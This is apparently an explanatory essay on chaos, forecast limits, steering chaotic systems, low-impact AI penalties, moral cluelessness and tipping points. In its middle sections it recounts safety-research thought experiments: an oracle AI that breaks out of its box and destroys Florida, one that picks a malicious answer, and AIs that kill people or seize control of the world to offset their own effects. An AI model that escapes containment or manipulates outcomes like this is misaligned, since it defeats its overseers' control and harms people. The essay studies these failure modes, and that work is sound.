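The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found nearly the same rule in a model of a fluid heated from below. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he solved three equations for the fluid's motion on a computer and recorded the successive peaks of one variable. Each peak determined the next by a rule that resembled a folded version of the doubling map. The folded version sends M to 2M when M is below one half and to 2 − 2M when M is above it. Under this rule, a small gap between two values also grows to 2^k times its size after k steps.

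A small change to a chaotic system fades if it lies along a direction in which the system shrinks differences. In Lorenz's model, a small cloud of starting states shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its volume in one typical circuit, even as it stretches. But nearly any change has some part along the stretching direction, and that part eventually dominates.

### Why weather forecasts run out

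If errors grew at a constant exponential rate, a forecaster could always predict further ahead by measuring more accurately. Halving the initial error would extend the forecast by one doubling time, however small the error already was. Lorenz came to doubt that this is true of the atmosphere.

In his talk *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He said that small errors in the coarse pattern of the weather, which weather stations can resolve, double in about three days, while errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. Within a day or so, the fine errors also cause errors in the coarse pattern, though Lorenz considered this less firmly established. Halving the errors in the coarse pattern would by itself extend a forecast by three days, while halving the errors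 in the clouds would add only hours.

Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that each scale has its own limit of predictability: about an hour for clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

The limit can be finite no matter how small the initial error is, if smaller errors double faster. Suppose that the last doubling takes two days, and each earlier doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one after it. Even infinitely many doublings would then take a total of only 2 / 0.15, or about 13.3 days.

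| Initial error, as a share of its final size | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 2 days | Time if smaller errors double faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10 | 20 days | 10.7 days |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 40 days | 12.8 days |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 60 days | 13.2 days |
| As small as anyone likes | No limit | No limit | 13.3 days |

Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for the behaviour in the last column. Chaos alone gives the column before it.

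The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Newer physics-based simulations give similar figures. For *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran a conventional weather model several times from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's measurements. In the most detailed version, the variance of the winds between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days it was doubling about once a day. Coarser versions of the model put the limit at 12 to 13 days, using a threshold for a useless forecast that Selz and Craig describe as arbitrary.

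If these simulations are right, the flood forecaster's answer changes the weather as well as the evacuation. A yes sends out ambulances, and their movement disturbs the air. About two or three weeks later, the region could have different storms from those that would have followed a no. But Lorenz pointed out that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that such disturbances change the order of weather events without changing how often they occur. Whether an effect counts as impact when nobody could have controlled it is a separate question.

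Nobody can directly prove that a small disturbance changed the weather, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Lorenz left open whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas, partly because a disturbance that spreads thousands of miles within one hemisphere might still not cross the equator.

### What machine-learned weather models show

Weather models that learn from decades of past data, instead of solving the equations of physics, now match or beat conventional forecasts on many measures. Researchers can also use them to study the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, but the results conflict with those of the physics models.

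In 2023, Selz and Craig tested one such model, Pangu-Weather. Tiny errors grew very slowly in it, so the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is, according to LMU Munich, where the study was done. Their 2026 study covered six learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors of every size grew at the same constant rate, which would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, errors grew rapidly at first, but this growth came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the rapid early growth disappeared when Selz and Craig moved the calculation from a graphics processor to an ordinary one.

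*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones over time, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this is uneven, because at a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with errors that were already as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM's errors had room to grow, and they didn't grow as expected.

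Some AI weather models probably understate the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, large-scale errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on the full data showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version was much closer to a physics model in how it amplified tiny errors, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

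A learned weather model can forecast well partly because it averages over clouds, smoothing out small errors that would otherwise spread. The same averaging makes the model doubtful evidence of how fast a tiny change grows in the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence. They adjusted the starting conditions of a learned model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 percent. When they fitted a smaller set of starting times over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and stayed useful by the common standard for 27.5 days. They argue that if errors in the clouds ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced a forecast that followed the real atmosphere for a month. Small-scale errors may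 therefore affect the large patterns only weakly.

This is a serious challenge, but the method needs to know the later weather in advance, so it can't produce a month-long forecast. Some of the adjustments corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. At four days, they cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 percent. The fitted starting conditions may also have compensated for the later effects of clouds that GraphCast can't represent. Selz and Craig still consider conventional models more reliable on this question, and for very small errors that seems the safer assumption.

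The dispute affects when one bit would change the weather more than whether it would. GraphCast is also chaotic, and small differences between its runs double about once a day. At that rate, a change of one part in a billion takes about a month to reach full size, compared with roughly two weeks in the physics models.

### Steering with small pushes

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast can help someone who knows the system well to control it. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed with a numerical example that small, well-timed adjustments can make a chaotic system repeat a regular cycle. A chaotic system contains infinitely many such cycles, but they are unstable, so the system passes near one, follows it for a while and drifts off. The method is to wait until the system comes close to the chosen cycle and then correct each small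 drift before it grows.

The doubling map has a cycle that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a controller can add or subtract at most 0.001 after each step. If x is within 0.0005 of the cycle, the next step doubles the error to at most 0.001, which the controller can cancel. Only 0.2 percent of the range is that close, so the controller has to wait about 500 steps on average. After that, it needs to make only tiny corrections, but it has to keep making them, because even an error of one part in a billion, left alone, would take x away from the cycle within about 30 steps.

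Targeting avoids the wait by using the growth of small changes. A push of 0.001 grows to 0.512 in nine steps, so the controller can put x anywhere in the range by then if it chooses the right push between −0.001 and 0.001. To land within 0.0005 of the target, it must know x and set the push with a combined error of less than one part in a million.

Choosing the size of a push to reach one of 1,000 landing places takes about 10 bits. A controller that can only push by 0.001 or do nothing outputs one bit, and its two possible landing places are about half the range apart after nine steps. However, the controller doesn't choose where those two places are, and without a precise measurement of x it can't tell which is better.

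NASA used targeting on a much larger scale with the spacecraft ISEE-3. From 1978 it circled a point between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, to study the solar wind. Orbits around this point are unstable, so small changes in speed lead to very different paths. In 1982, flight engineers began a series of small engine burns that took the craft past the Moon five times, the last at a height of about 120 kilometres. The Moon's gravity provided much of the change in course, and in September 1985 the craft flew through the tail of the comet Giacobini-Zinner, becoming the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

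The engineers had advantages that nobody has with the weather. Only a few bodies pulled on the spacecraft, physicists knew their gravity very accurately, and the team could track the craft and correct its course between burns.

### Simulated weather control

Since 2022, researchers have tried the same idea on simulated weather. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun began with Lorenz's three equations, whose solutions wander between two wings of a butterfly-shaped figure. They used small pushes to keep the system in one chosen wing. The pushes could be smaller than 3 percent of the error in the simulated measurements when they used longer forecasts to choose them.

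Later experiments try to prevent extreme events. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) uses the Lorenz-96 model with a ring of 40 variables, and defines an extreme event as a value that the model exceeds about 0.1 percent of the time. The controller intervenes only when most of its forecasts predict such an event within the equivalent of one day. The paper also looks for interventions that change only a few of the 40 variables, since a real project could hardly push on the whole atmosphere.

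*Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports complete success in a simpler model of large-scale winds. Small pushes, timed by how fast nearby states were separating, kept a measure of eddy strength below a danger threshold under forcings that represented all four seasons. The threshold was the measure's 90th percentile, so strong eddies are fairly common without control. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) uses a simulated tropical cyclone, where the controller changes the water vapour in the lowest layer of air over two days.

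These successes show that control is possible in principle when the controller has a good model. In the simple systems, the "weather" follows a few known equations, and a push changes exactly the variable the researcher wants to change. Neither is true of the real atmosphere. The control instructions are also much longer than a yes or no. For the cyclone, they are maps of how much water vapour to add or remove at each place, and they change as the storm develops.

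### The flow of information that control needs

Steering an unstable system takes a minimum flow of information, which the data-rate theorem specifies. Suppose that a controller knows the state to within an interval of width L, and that each step stretches the interval by a factor a. A message of R bits can report which of 2^R equal parts contains the state. After one step and one message, the remaining uncertainty is aL / 2^R. It stays bounded only if 2^R is at least a, so the controller needs

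R ≥ log₂ a bits per step

If a system stretches in several directions, the bits needed for each direction add up. Directions that shrink need no bits, because errors along them disappear on their own. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum number of bits per step for linear systems as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable growth factors. A system with growth factors of 2, 4 and 0.5 therefore needs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

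To hold the doubling map steady, a controller needs at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step, the same as the one extra binary digit a forecaster needs for each extra step of prediction. In general, a controller needs at least λ / ln 2 bits per unit of time for a growing direction with Lyapunov exponent λ. The faster a system amplifies small pushes, the easier it is to disturb and the more information the controller needs to hold it steady.

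A controller needs more information when outside disturbances affect the system. If noise adds an uncertainty of w at each step, a controller of the doubling map that receives one bit per step turns an uncertainty of L into L + w, so the uncertainty grows without limit. With three possible messages instead of two, L becomes 2L/3 + w, and the uncertainty settles at 3w. An imperfect model of the system also adds uncertainty, and *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives limits for controllers that know the growth factors only roughly.

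The theorem applies to holding a system on a chosen path, which is more than some purposes require. Preventing floods in a town, for example, doesn't require controlling the exact position of every cloud. As the 2019 paper emphasises, holding a nonlinear system's state at a point and keeping it inside a region are fundamentally different problems, so the linear formula may not give the right minimum for both.

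For a sense of scale, suppose the atmosphere had 100 independent directions in which errors doubled every three days. Keeping it on a chosen path would take at least 33 bits a day, all based on fresh measurements and a good model. The flood forecaster sends one bit an evening, and that bit affects the atmosphere only through the ambulances sent out in response.

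## When an unpredictable effect counts as impact

An answer can have a very large realised effect and an expected impact of zero. For example, a yes from the flood forecaster sends out ambulances, which affect the weather. Suppose that after either answer there is a 10 percent chance that a storm later in the year kills 100 people, and that whether this happens after a yes is independent of whether it would happen after a no. Compared with a no, a yes then has a 9 percent chance of causing a deadly storm and a 9 percent chance of preventing one. On average, the two death tolls differ by 18. But the expected toll is 10 after either answer, so the expected impact of a yes instead of a no is zero.

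Let V₁ be the value of what happens after a 1, V₀ the value of what happens after a 0, and E the expected value. Then:

average size of the realised effect = E|V₁ − V₀|

size of the expected impact = |E(V₁) − E(V₀)|

The expected impact is never the larger of the two. They are equal if the effect always goes in the same direction, and the expected impact shrinks towards zero as the good and bad possibilities come closer to balancing.

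| Effect of a yes instead of a no | Average size of the realised effect | Size of the expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hospital director's decision | 16 lives | 14.4 lives |
| Through storms later in the year | 18 lives | 0 |

If a director who would evacuate after a no would also evacuate after a yes, the yes changes the director's decision with probability 0.8. The change saves 38 lives in a flood and loses 2 otherwise, so its average effect is 20 lives, ignoring whether they are saved or lost. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 16. The forecaster's influence on the weather is therefore slightly more important than its influence on the hospital when measured by realised effects, but has no importance when measured by expected impact.

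### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers who want an AI to avoid large side effects have to decide which of these quantities it should keep small. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* gives the AI the objective

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The reward has an upper limit, so that the AI can't justify an enormous penalty with an enormous reward. The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that world possible, the designers send the start signal through a noisy wire that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

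Any action moves particles about, so worlds with and without the AI always differ in detail. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into cells, using billions of varied measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same measurements count as the same. One possible penalty is then the largest gap in probability for any cell W:

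R = maximum over W of |P(W if the AI is on) − P(W if it is off)|

In an earlier version of the idea, posted online in 2012, Armstrong explained why the AI should estimate the two probabilities before subtracting them. Suppose switching the AI on moves a hurricane, and nobody knows where. An AI that estimates the size of the change directly will find it large, because a hurricane has almost certainly moved. But if the hurricane is equally likely to hit any of 100 stretches of coast, each stretch has a 1 percent chance of being hit whether the AI is on or off, so subtracting the two probabilities gives zero.

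The largest-gap formula is too lenient when there are many cells. For example, 100 independent yes/no measurements might each be equally likely to come out either way without the AI. If the AI forces 50 of them to come out yes, it has changed the world drastically, but even the most likely cells now have a probability of only 2^−50, so R is less than one in a quadrillion. Adding the gaps over all the cells and halving the total would give almost the maximum of 1, and would still give zero for the hurricane. The paper offers its formula only as an example and allows for others.

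One alternative measure is the largest change in expected value across a large set of possible goals, which is close to q × S. Another is how hard the AI would be to detect. If no trace remains of whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the measure is the share of all data about the future that an ideal reasoner would need before the evidence favoured "on" or "off" by about ten to one.

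### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 proposal with a story about a one-bit oracle. Someone asks the oracle whether a certain Turing machine, an idealised computer program, ever halts, and it answers "YES". Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

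For the story to work, tiny disturbances must grow into hurricanes, which is a fair description of chaos. The penalty must also count the missing hurricane, the oracle must know about it, and destroying Florida must incur a smaller penalty than leaving it alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the penalty compares probabilities in the AI's own beliefs, and that a sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. Many other things affect the hurricane just as much, and the AI can't predict them. He compared the hurricane to the XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. (The XOR of a set of events is 1 if an odd number of them happen, and 0 otherwise.) In response to the last premise, Christiano said that the AI can always do nothing, so if the reward for its task is at most 1, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers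 would only need a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for vast engineering projects.

A commenter called wedrifid disagreed about the sneeze, arguing that in the story it prevented a hurricane that would otherwise have come. Wedrifid added that a "background probability" of hurricanes exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen. This is correct about the realised effect, and it is consistent with Christiano's argument, which was about expected impact and so depends on what somebody knows.

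### The XOR calculation

In an XOR, flipping any one input always flips the result. Suppose that one input is the oracle's bit and that there are n others. An observer has a best guess about each of the others, and each guess is wrong with probability ε, independently of the rest. The wrong guesses cancel out if there are an even number of them, and otherwise they reverse the prediction. The oracle's bit therefore changes the probability of a hurricane by the chance of an even number of wrong guesses minus the chance of an odd number. Each guess contributes a factor of (1 − ε) − ε, so:

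shift in probability = (1 − 2ε)^n

With 1,000 other inputs and 1 percent uncertainty about each, the shift is 0.98^1000, or about 2 in a billion. If the hurricane would kill 10,000 people, the oracle's bit is certain to cause or prevent all of those deaths, but its expected impact is less than 0.00002 lives.

| Uncertainty about each other input | Shift with 10 other inputs | Shift with 100 other inputs | Shift with 1,000 other inputs |
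|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.001% | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

If even one of the other inputs is a fair coin toss, the shift is exactly zero. Christiano said at first that a single input is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the rest. wedrifid pointed out that any information about every one of them is enough. This follows from the formula, because the shift is above zero as long as no input is a fair coin toss. But the shift falls exponentially as n grows, and for his million events with 1 percent uncertainty, it would have more than 8,700 zeros after the decimal point.

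The bottom row of the table shows that the result depends on whose uncertainty goes into the formula. An observer with 1 percent uncertainty about each of 1,000 inputs can do almost nothing with the bit, while one who is a thousand times better informed can practically choose whether the hurricane comes. The sneeze has the same realised effect in either case. A more capable AI will know more, but the research group AI Impacts notes that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with even a small amount of uncertainty.

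The calculation also requires the errors to be independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 guesses rest on one assumption, so they are either all right or all wrong. An even number of wrong guesses leaves the XOR unchanged, so the observer knows it for certain and the oracle's bit shifts the probability by 1. With 999 guesses, the shift would be 0.98.

Real weather is not an XOR, and the probability of a hurricane in Florida is not 50%. Christiano argued that the conclusion still holds as long as the outcome is sensitive enough to many inputs. With a lot of random input, a chaotic system produces a typical spread of outcomes, and changing one input barely alters that spread. This seems right for a sneeze, but it fails for an effect that travels by a short route with few unknowns along it.

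### An effect that the oracle can foresee

wedrifid then described an effect of this kind. The oracle again receives a question about a Turing machine, but this time the machine halts only if a certain theorem is true, so a yes amounts to a proof of the theorem. The researchers don't yet know that they need the theorem for an advance in applied physics, and that the advance would lead to a new technology for producing energy. The oracle can work this out.

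A yes here makes a particular outcome more likely, unlike a single input to an XOR of a million events. Suppose three further steps must succeed after the yes: from theorem to physics, from physics to a working technology, and from there to widespread use. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and widespread use would never follow a no, the yes raises the chance of widespread use by 0.8³, or about 0.5.

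Staying silent would also have an effect. wedrifid pointed out that a refusal might be worse than a yes, because it would show the researchers how significant the answer was. If the oracle turned itself off, its makers would probably go on to build a different AI. As a partial remedy, the proposal let a random event occasionally replace the output with a blank, so that people who saw a blank could attribute it to chance.

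Yudkowsky welcomed wedrifid's example, arguing that one predictable butterfly effect is enough to defeat the hope that all such effects will cancel out. Christiano fell back on a narrower design. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and the penalty counts only what happens outside during the next hour. Before the hour is over, the operators destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read afterwards. Yudkowsky asked how this differed from an AI that cares only about the next hour, gives an answer of N bits, and is then blown up. Christiano replied that the penalty would discourage the AI from breaking out to get its reward. But he conceded that the AI could still choose its answer maliciously, and was "very skeptical" that anyone could prevent this. For an oracle that answers yes or no, the penalty would therefore cover none of the answer's effects.

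### The voter's breakfast

Armstrong and Levinstein's own test case also depends on one bit, an AI's choice between apricots and biscuits. On the morning of a very close election, the AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice over Bob. Alice wins because of that vote. The effect is large, but the two researchers say it shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election this close. They propose to judge the AI by the changes that somebody could have predicted beforehand.

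This verdict is justified because the voter is unpredictable. Suppose the AI believes that serving apricots raises the chance of a vote for Alice by one percentage point, and that a single vote has one chance in 10 million of deciding the result. Serving apricots then raises Alice's chance of winning by one in a billion. If the AI instead knew how the voter would react and that the vote would be decisive, choosing the breakfast would amount to choosing the winner. The election would be just as close, and the same minor things could still have swung it, so closeness alone is not enough to justify the verdict.

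Accidents also add up differently from deliberate choices. Suppose 1,000 important decisions are so finely balanced that breakfast could tip any of them. Accidents would tip about half of them each way, with a split rarely more uneven than 550 to 450. An AI that could foresee the effects of the breakfasts it chose could tip all 1,000 in the direction it preferred. If we excused each case because something else might have tipped the decision, we would overlook the change in the total.

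### Holding the weather still

Arbital's *Low impact* describes two opposite ways that chaos can defeat a badly chosen penalty. If the penalty counts realised effects, every action already receives the full penalty, because every action eventually moves all the air in the atmosphere. Sending a hurricane to a chosen place would then add nothing to the AI's penalty. Alternatively, the AI could try to reduce the penalty by making the world less sensitive to its actions. It might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturbed the weather, or spread through the galaxies to keep everything as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Yudkowsky's original complaint in 2012 was much the same. He said that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects.

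Penalising expected impact instead removes most of the incentive to do this. A sneeze adds almost nothing to the AI's penalty, so the AI gains nothing by undoing its effects, while a deliberately aimed hurricane adds a great deal. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), also concludes that a measure of impact should count effects that somebody can predict.

Arbital raises the concern that if only foreseeable effects count, an AI might be allowed to release environmental poisons as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. If a poison will kill 10 people at random in a population of 10 million, each person's risk of death rises by only one in a million, but expected deaths rise by 10. A penalty would therefore catch the poisoning if it included total expected deaths, but not if it measured only the largest change for any one person.

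Choosing what to measure requires some idea of what people care about. Naiff and Goel recount an example in which an AI has slightly unbalanced the Earth and can predict that this will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. The change moves an immense amount of mass, so if a penalty counted mass, the penalty for killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

The AI also has a reason to interfere when it can foresee the effects. Arbital describes an imagined AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths constant. Changing the baseline helps with some of these cases. If the baseline is a world where the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to reverse changes it has already made, even when doing so would cause harm. Naiff and Goel describe an alternative, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But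 a self-driving car in the middle of a bend would crash if it did nothing, so doing nothing is a strange standard for it. Some reversals are also welcome, as when a robot opens a door to fetch the groceries and closes it afterwards.

### Cluelessness in ethics

Moral philosophers have argued about the same two quantities without reference to AI. In 2000, James Lenman used unforeseeable effects to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument. Many important acts, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people are later born. Everything those people do is a further consequence of the act, so the foreseeable consequences are only a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on actual consequences, hardly anyone can tell whether an act is right,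 and it is almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people do know that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts much of this as a description of realised effects. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born and lives a different life. These effects grow over time because the number of people affected increases with each generation.

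Greaves uses a result about random walks to argue that good and bad effects need not cancel out, however many there are. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract the same amount, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of n. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each worth plus or minus 1. The unforeseen effects will add up to about 80 units on average, in one direction or the other. The chance that helping turns out better overall than walking past is then only about 50.4 percent.

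The expected impact of helping is still exactly 1 unit. Any unforeseen effect is as likely to follow from helping but not from walking past as from walking past but not from helping, so Greaves argues that these effects add nothing to the difference in expected value. People who choose by expected value can therefore base such decisions on what they can foresee. The MIT notes add that the known reasons don't become weaker because larger unknown ones may exist, just as one life doesn't lose value when other lives are also at stake.

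Lenman had anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. If the colour of a book's cover is unknown, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks this is much less of a problem than Lenman supposes, since a person can often see that a division is artificial. In the case of the old lady, swapping "help" and "walk past" leaves the evidence unchanged, so equal probabilities seem hard to avoid.

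Other replies question how much the argument proves against consequentialism in particular. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the argument to scepticism about the external world. People might be unable to know what the world is really like, but that is a poor reason to deny that there is a real world, and Dorsey argues that ignorance of consequences is no better a reason to reject consequentialism. *Clues for Consequentialists* uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act. A forum post that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that invisible consequences can still matter in principle and that they don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

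The MIT notes also consider a narrower view, on which an act's consequences don't include what follows from another person's voluntary choice. On this view, the old lady's helper isn't responsible for what later children do. But the notes point out that this may give up too much of consequentialism, because the reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. The narrower view would also excuse the flood forecaster from any responsibility for the evacuation, since the director makes that decision.

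Greaves sees a real problem in what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, but the reasons point in different directions and aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

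wedrifid's energy technology looks like a complex case. Cheap energy might save lives by reducing poverty, or cost lives by making weapons easier to build. One careful analyst might estimate that it would save a million lives, and another that it would cost a million. Nothing in the evidence makes these estimates mirror images of each other, so there is no good reason to average them and set S to zero. The oracle can know that its yes makes the technology much more likely and still be unable to tell whether the expected impact is positive or negative.

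## Small pushes near tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small extra push moves a system into a different lasting state. People can often predict which way such a push will act, even if they can't tell whether it will be enough to tip the system. When they can, its effect doesn't cancel out on average, unlike the effect of a butterfly's wings on the weather.

### A system with two stable states

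A standard example needs only one equation:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast x changes, and h is a steady push from outside. When h = 0, the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The points at −1 and 1 are stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The point at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys.

Raising h moves the lower valley and the ridge towards each other. At a resting point, x³ − x equals h, and for negative x, x³ − x is at most 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. When h exceeds that value, the lower valley vanishes and only the upper one is left.

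A lasting push of 0.01 therefore does almost nothing at h = 0. It moves the system from −1 to about −0.995, and the system returns to −1 when the push ends. At h = 0.38, the system rests at about −0.63. The same push raises h to 0.39, where the lower state vanishes, so x climbs to about 1.16. When the push ends, x settles at about 1.15 and stays there. Returning the system to the lower state would require lowering h below −0.385, a change more than 75 times as large as the push that tipped it.

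The push must last long enough to move the system past the point where the ridge was, which takes about 16 units of time at h = 0.39. If the push ends sooner, the system slides back. A single yes or no can supply a lasting push if the receiver keeps acting on it, for example by leaving a new rule in force.

### Slow forcing, noise and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip and shows each in a simple model of the Earth's average temperature. In the model, a colder planet has more ice, which reflects more sunlight and cools the planet further. Below a certain temperature, this feedback cools the Earth until it freezes over.

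Slow forcing tips the model when sunlight weakens by 0.04 percent a year until the warm state vanishes, as the lower state does in the equation above. Noise can tip it even when every setting stays fixed, if random fluctuations carry the temperature past the ridge. The speed of a change can also tip it. Ashwin and colleagues gradually changed how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature, moving between the same two settings at different rates. The climate recovered at a rate of 0.18 per year but not at 0.19.

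Another of their examples shows why speed matters:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

For any fixed λ, this system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ. If λ rises at a steady rate r, the stable state moves and x must follow it. Writing y = x + λ gives dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a resting point only if r is no larger than μ. With μ = 1, x can follow the stable state at a rate of 0.99 but grows without limit at 1.01, even though a stable state exists at every moment. One bit that selects between two rates can therefore determine where a system ends up, even if λ reaches the same final value at both rates.

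Aiming a push requires knowing how close the threshold is. In the two-state equation, the system recovers from a small disturbance about ten times more slowly at h = 0.38 than at h = 0, and researchers have proposed using this kind of slowing as an early warning. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to assume that such warnings work when tipping is caused by noise or by how fast conditions change, since neither requires the original state to lose its stability.

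### Why the effect doesn't average out

If two copies of the two-state system receive identical random disturbances, but one also gets a slight upward push, the pushed copy can never fall below the other. If the two ever met, the push would move that copy above the other again. The push might lift the system into the upper state or stop it from falling out, but it can't make the system fall out or stop it from rising into that state.

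The push's expected impact is therefore as large as the average size of its actual effect. This argument applies to a system with one variable, and a system with many interacting parts may behave less simply. We can also know that a push favours the upper state without knowing whether that state is better.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose that volunteers are piling sandbags on the river embankment. With enough bags it will hold and save 1,000 houses, but any number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely to be enough. One more bag makes the difference only if it is the one that brings the total up to the threshold. The chance of this is the bag's pivotal probability, and it plays the part of q:

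expected impact = pivotal probability × S

For each bag, this is 1/1,000 × 1,000 houses, or one house. In general, if the threshold has N equally likely positions and crossing it is worth N units, one push is worth one unit on average. Almost every bag will turn out to have made no difference, and one will have saved all the houses.

Better information about how many bags are needed changes the expected value of adding one. If engineers establish that the embankment needs between 901 and 1,000 bags, with each number equally likely, a 501st bag has no chance of saving the houses, while a 951st has a 1 in 100 chance and so saves ten houses on average.

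### The chance of deciding an election

A vote in a two-candidate election is a single bit, and its pivotal probability is the chance that the other votes are tied. (With an odd number of other votes, a single vote can make or break a tie, and the expected impact is about the same.)

Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, proves a minimum for this chance. Let n be the number of other voters and p the probability that the underdog wins. The proof assumes that the probability distribution over one candidate's share of the vote has a single peak. On at least one side of the 50 percent mark there is then no peak, so the probabilities on that side never fall as the share approaches 50 percent. That side covers about n/2 possible results and has a total probability of at least p. A tie must be at least as likely as the average result on that side, so:

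chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2p / n

If two candidates have equal chances in an election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is at least 1/n. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, the minimum is 1/(5n). Ord points out that recounts don't defeat the argument, because one vote can still change the chance of getting or winning a recount.

Other models give very different answers. If each of n voters independently chooses a candidate with a probability of exactly 50 percent, the chance of a tie is roughly 1 in √n. Jason Brennan used the same kind of model with a probability such as 50.5 percent and got about 1 in 10^2,659 for a US presidential election. With 100 million independent voters, the result would typically vary by only about 0.005 percentage points, so half a point is an enormous lead. But nobody knows voters' leanings that precisely before an election.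 Ord also notes that in 1985 one extra vote in a single district would have decided control of the upper house in Victoria, Australia, where nearly 2.5 million people voted.

The minimum chance that one vote is decisive is low where one party dominates. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) responded to Ord's proof by observing that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, although at most 20 million people vote there. This is consistent with Ord's formula, which gives a minimum of only about 1 in 90 billion when there are 18 million voters and the underdog has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning.

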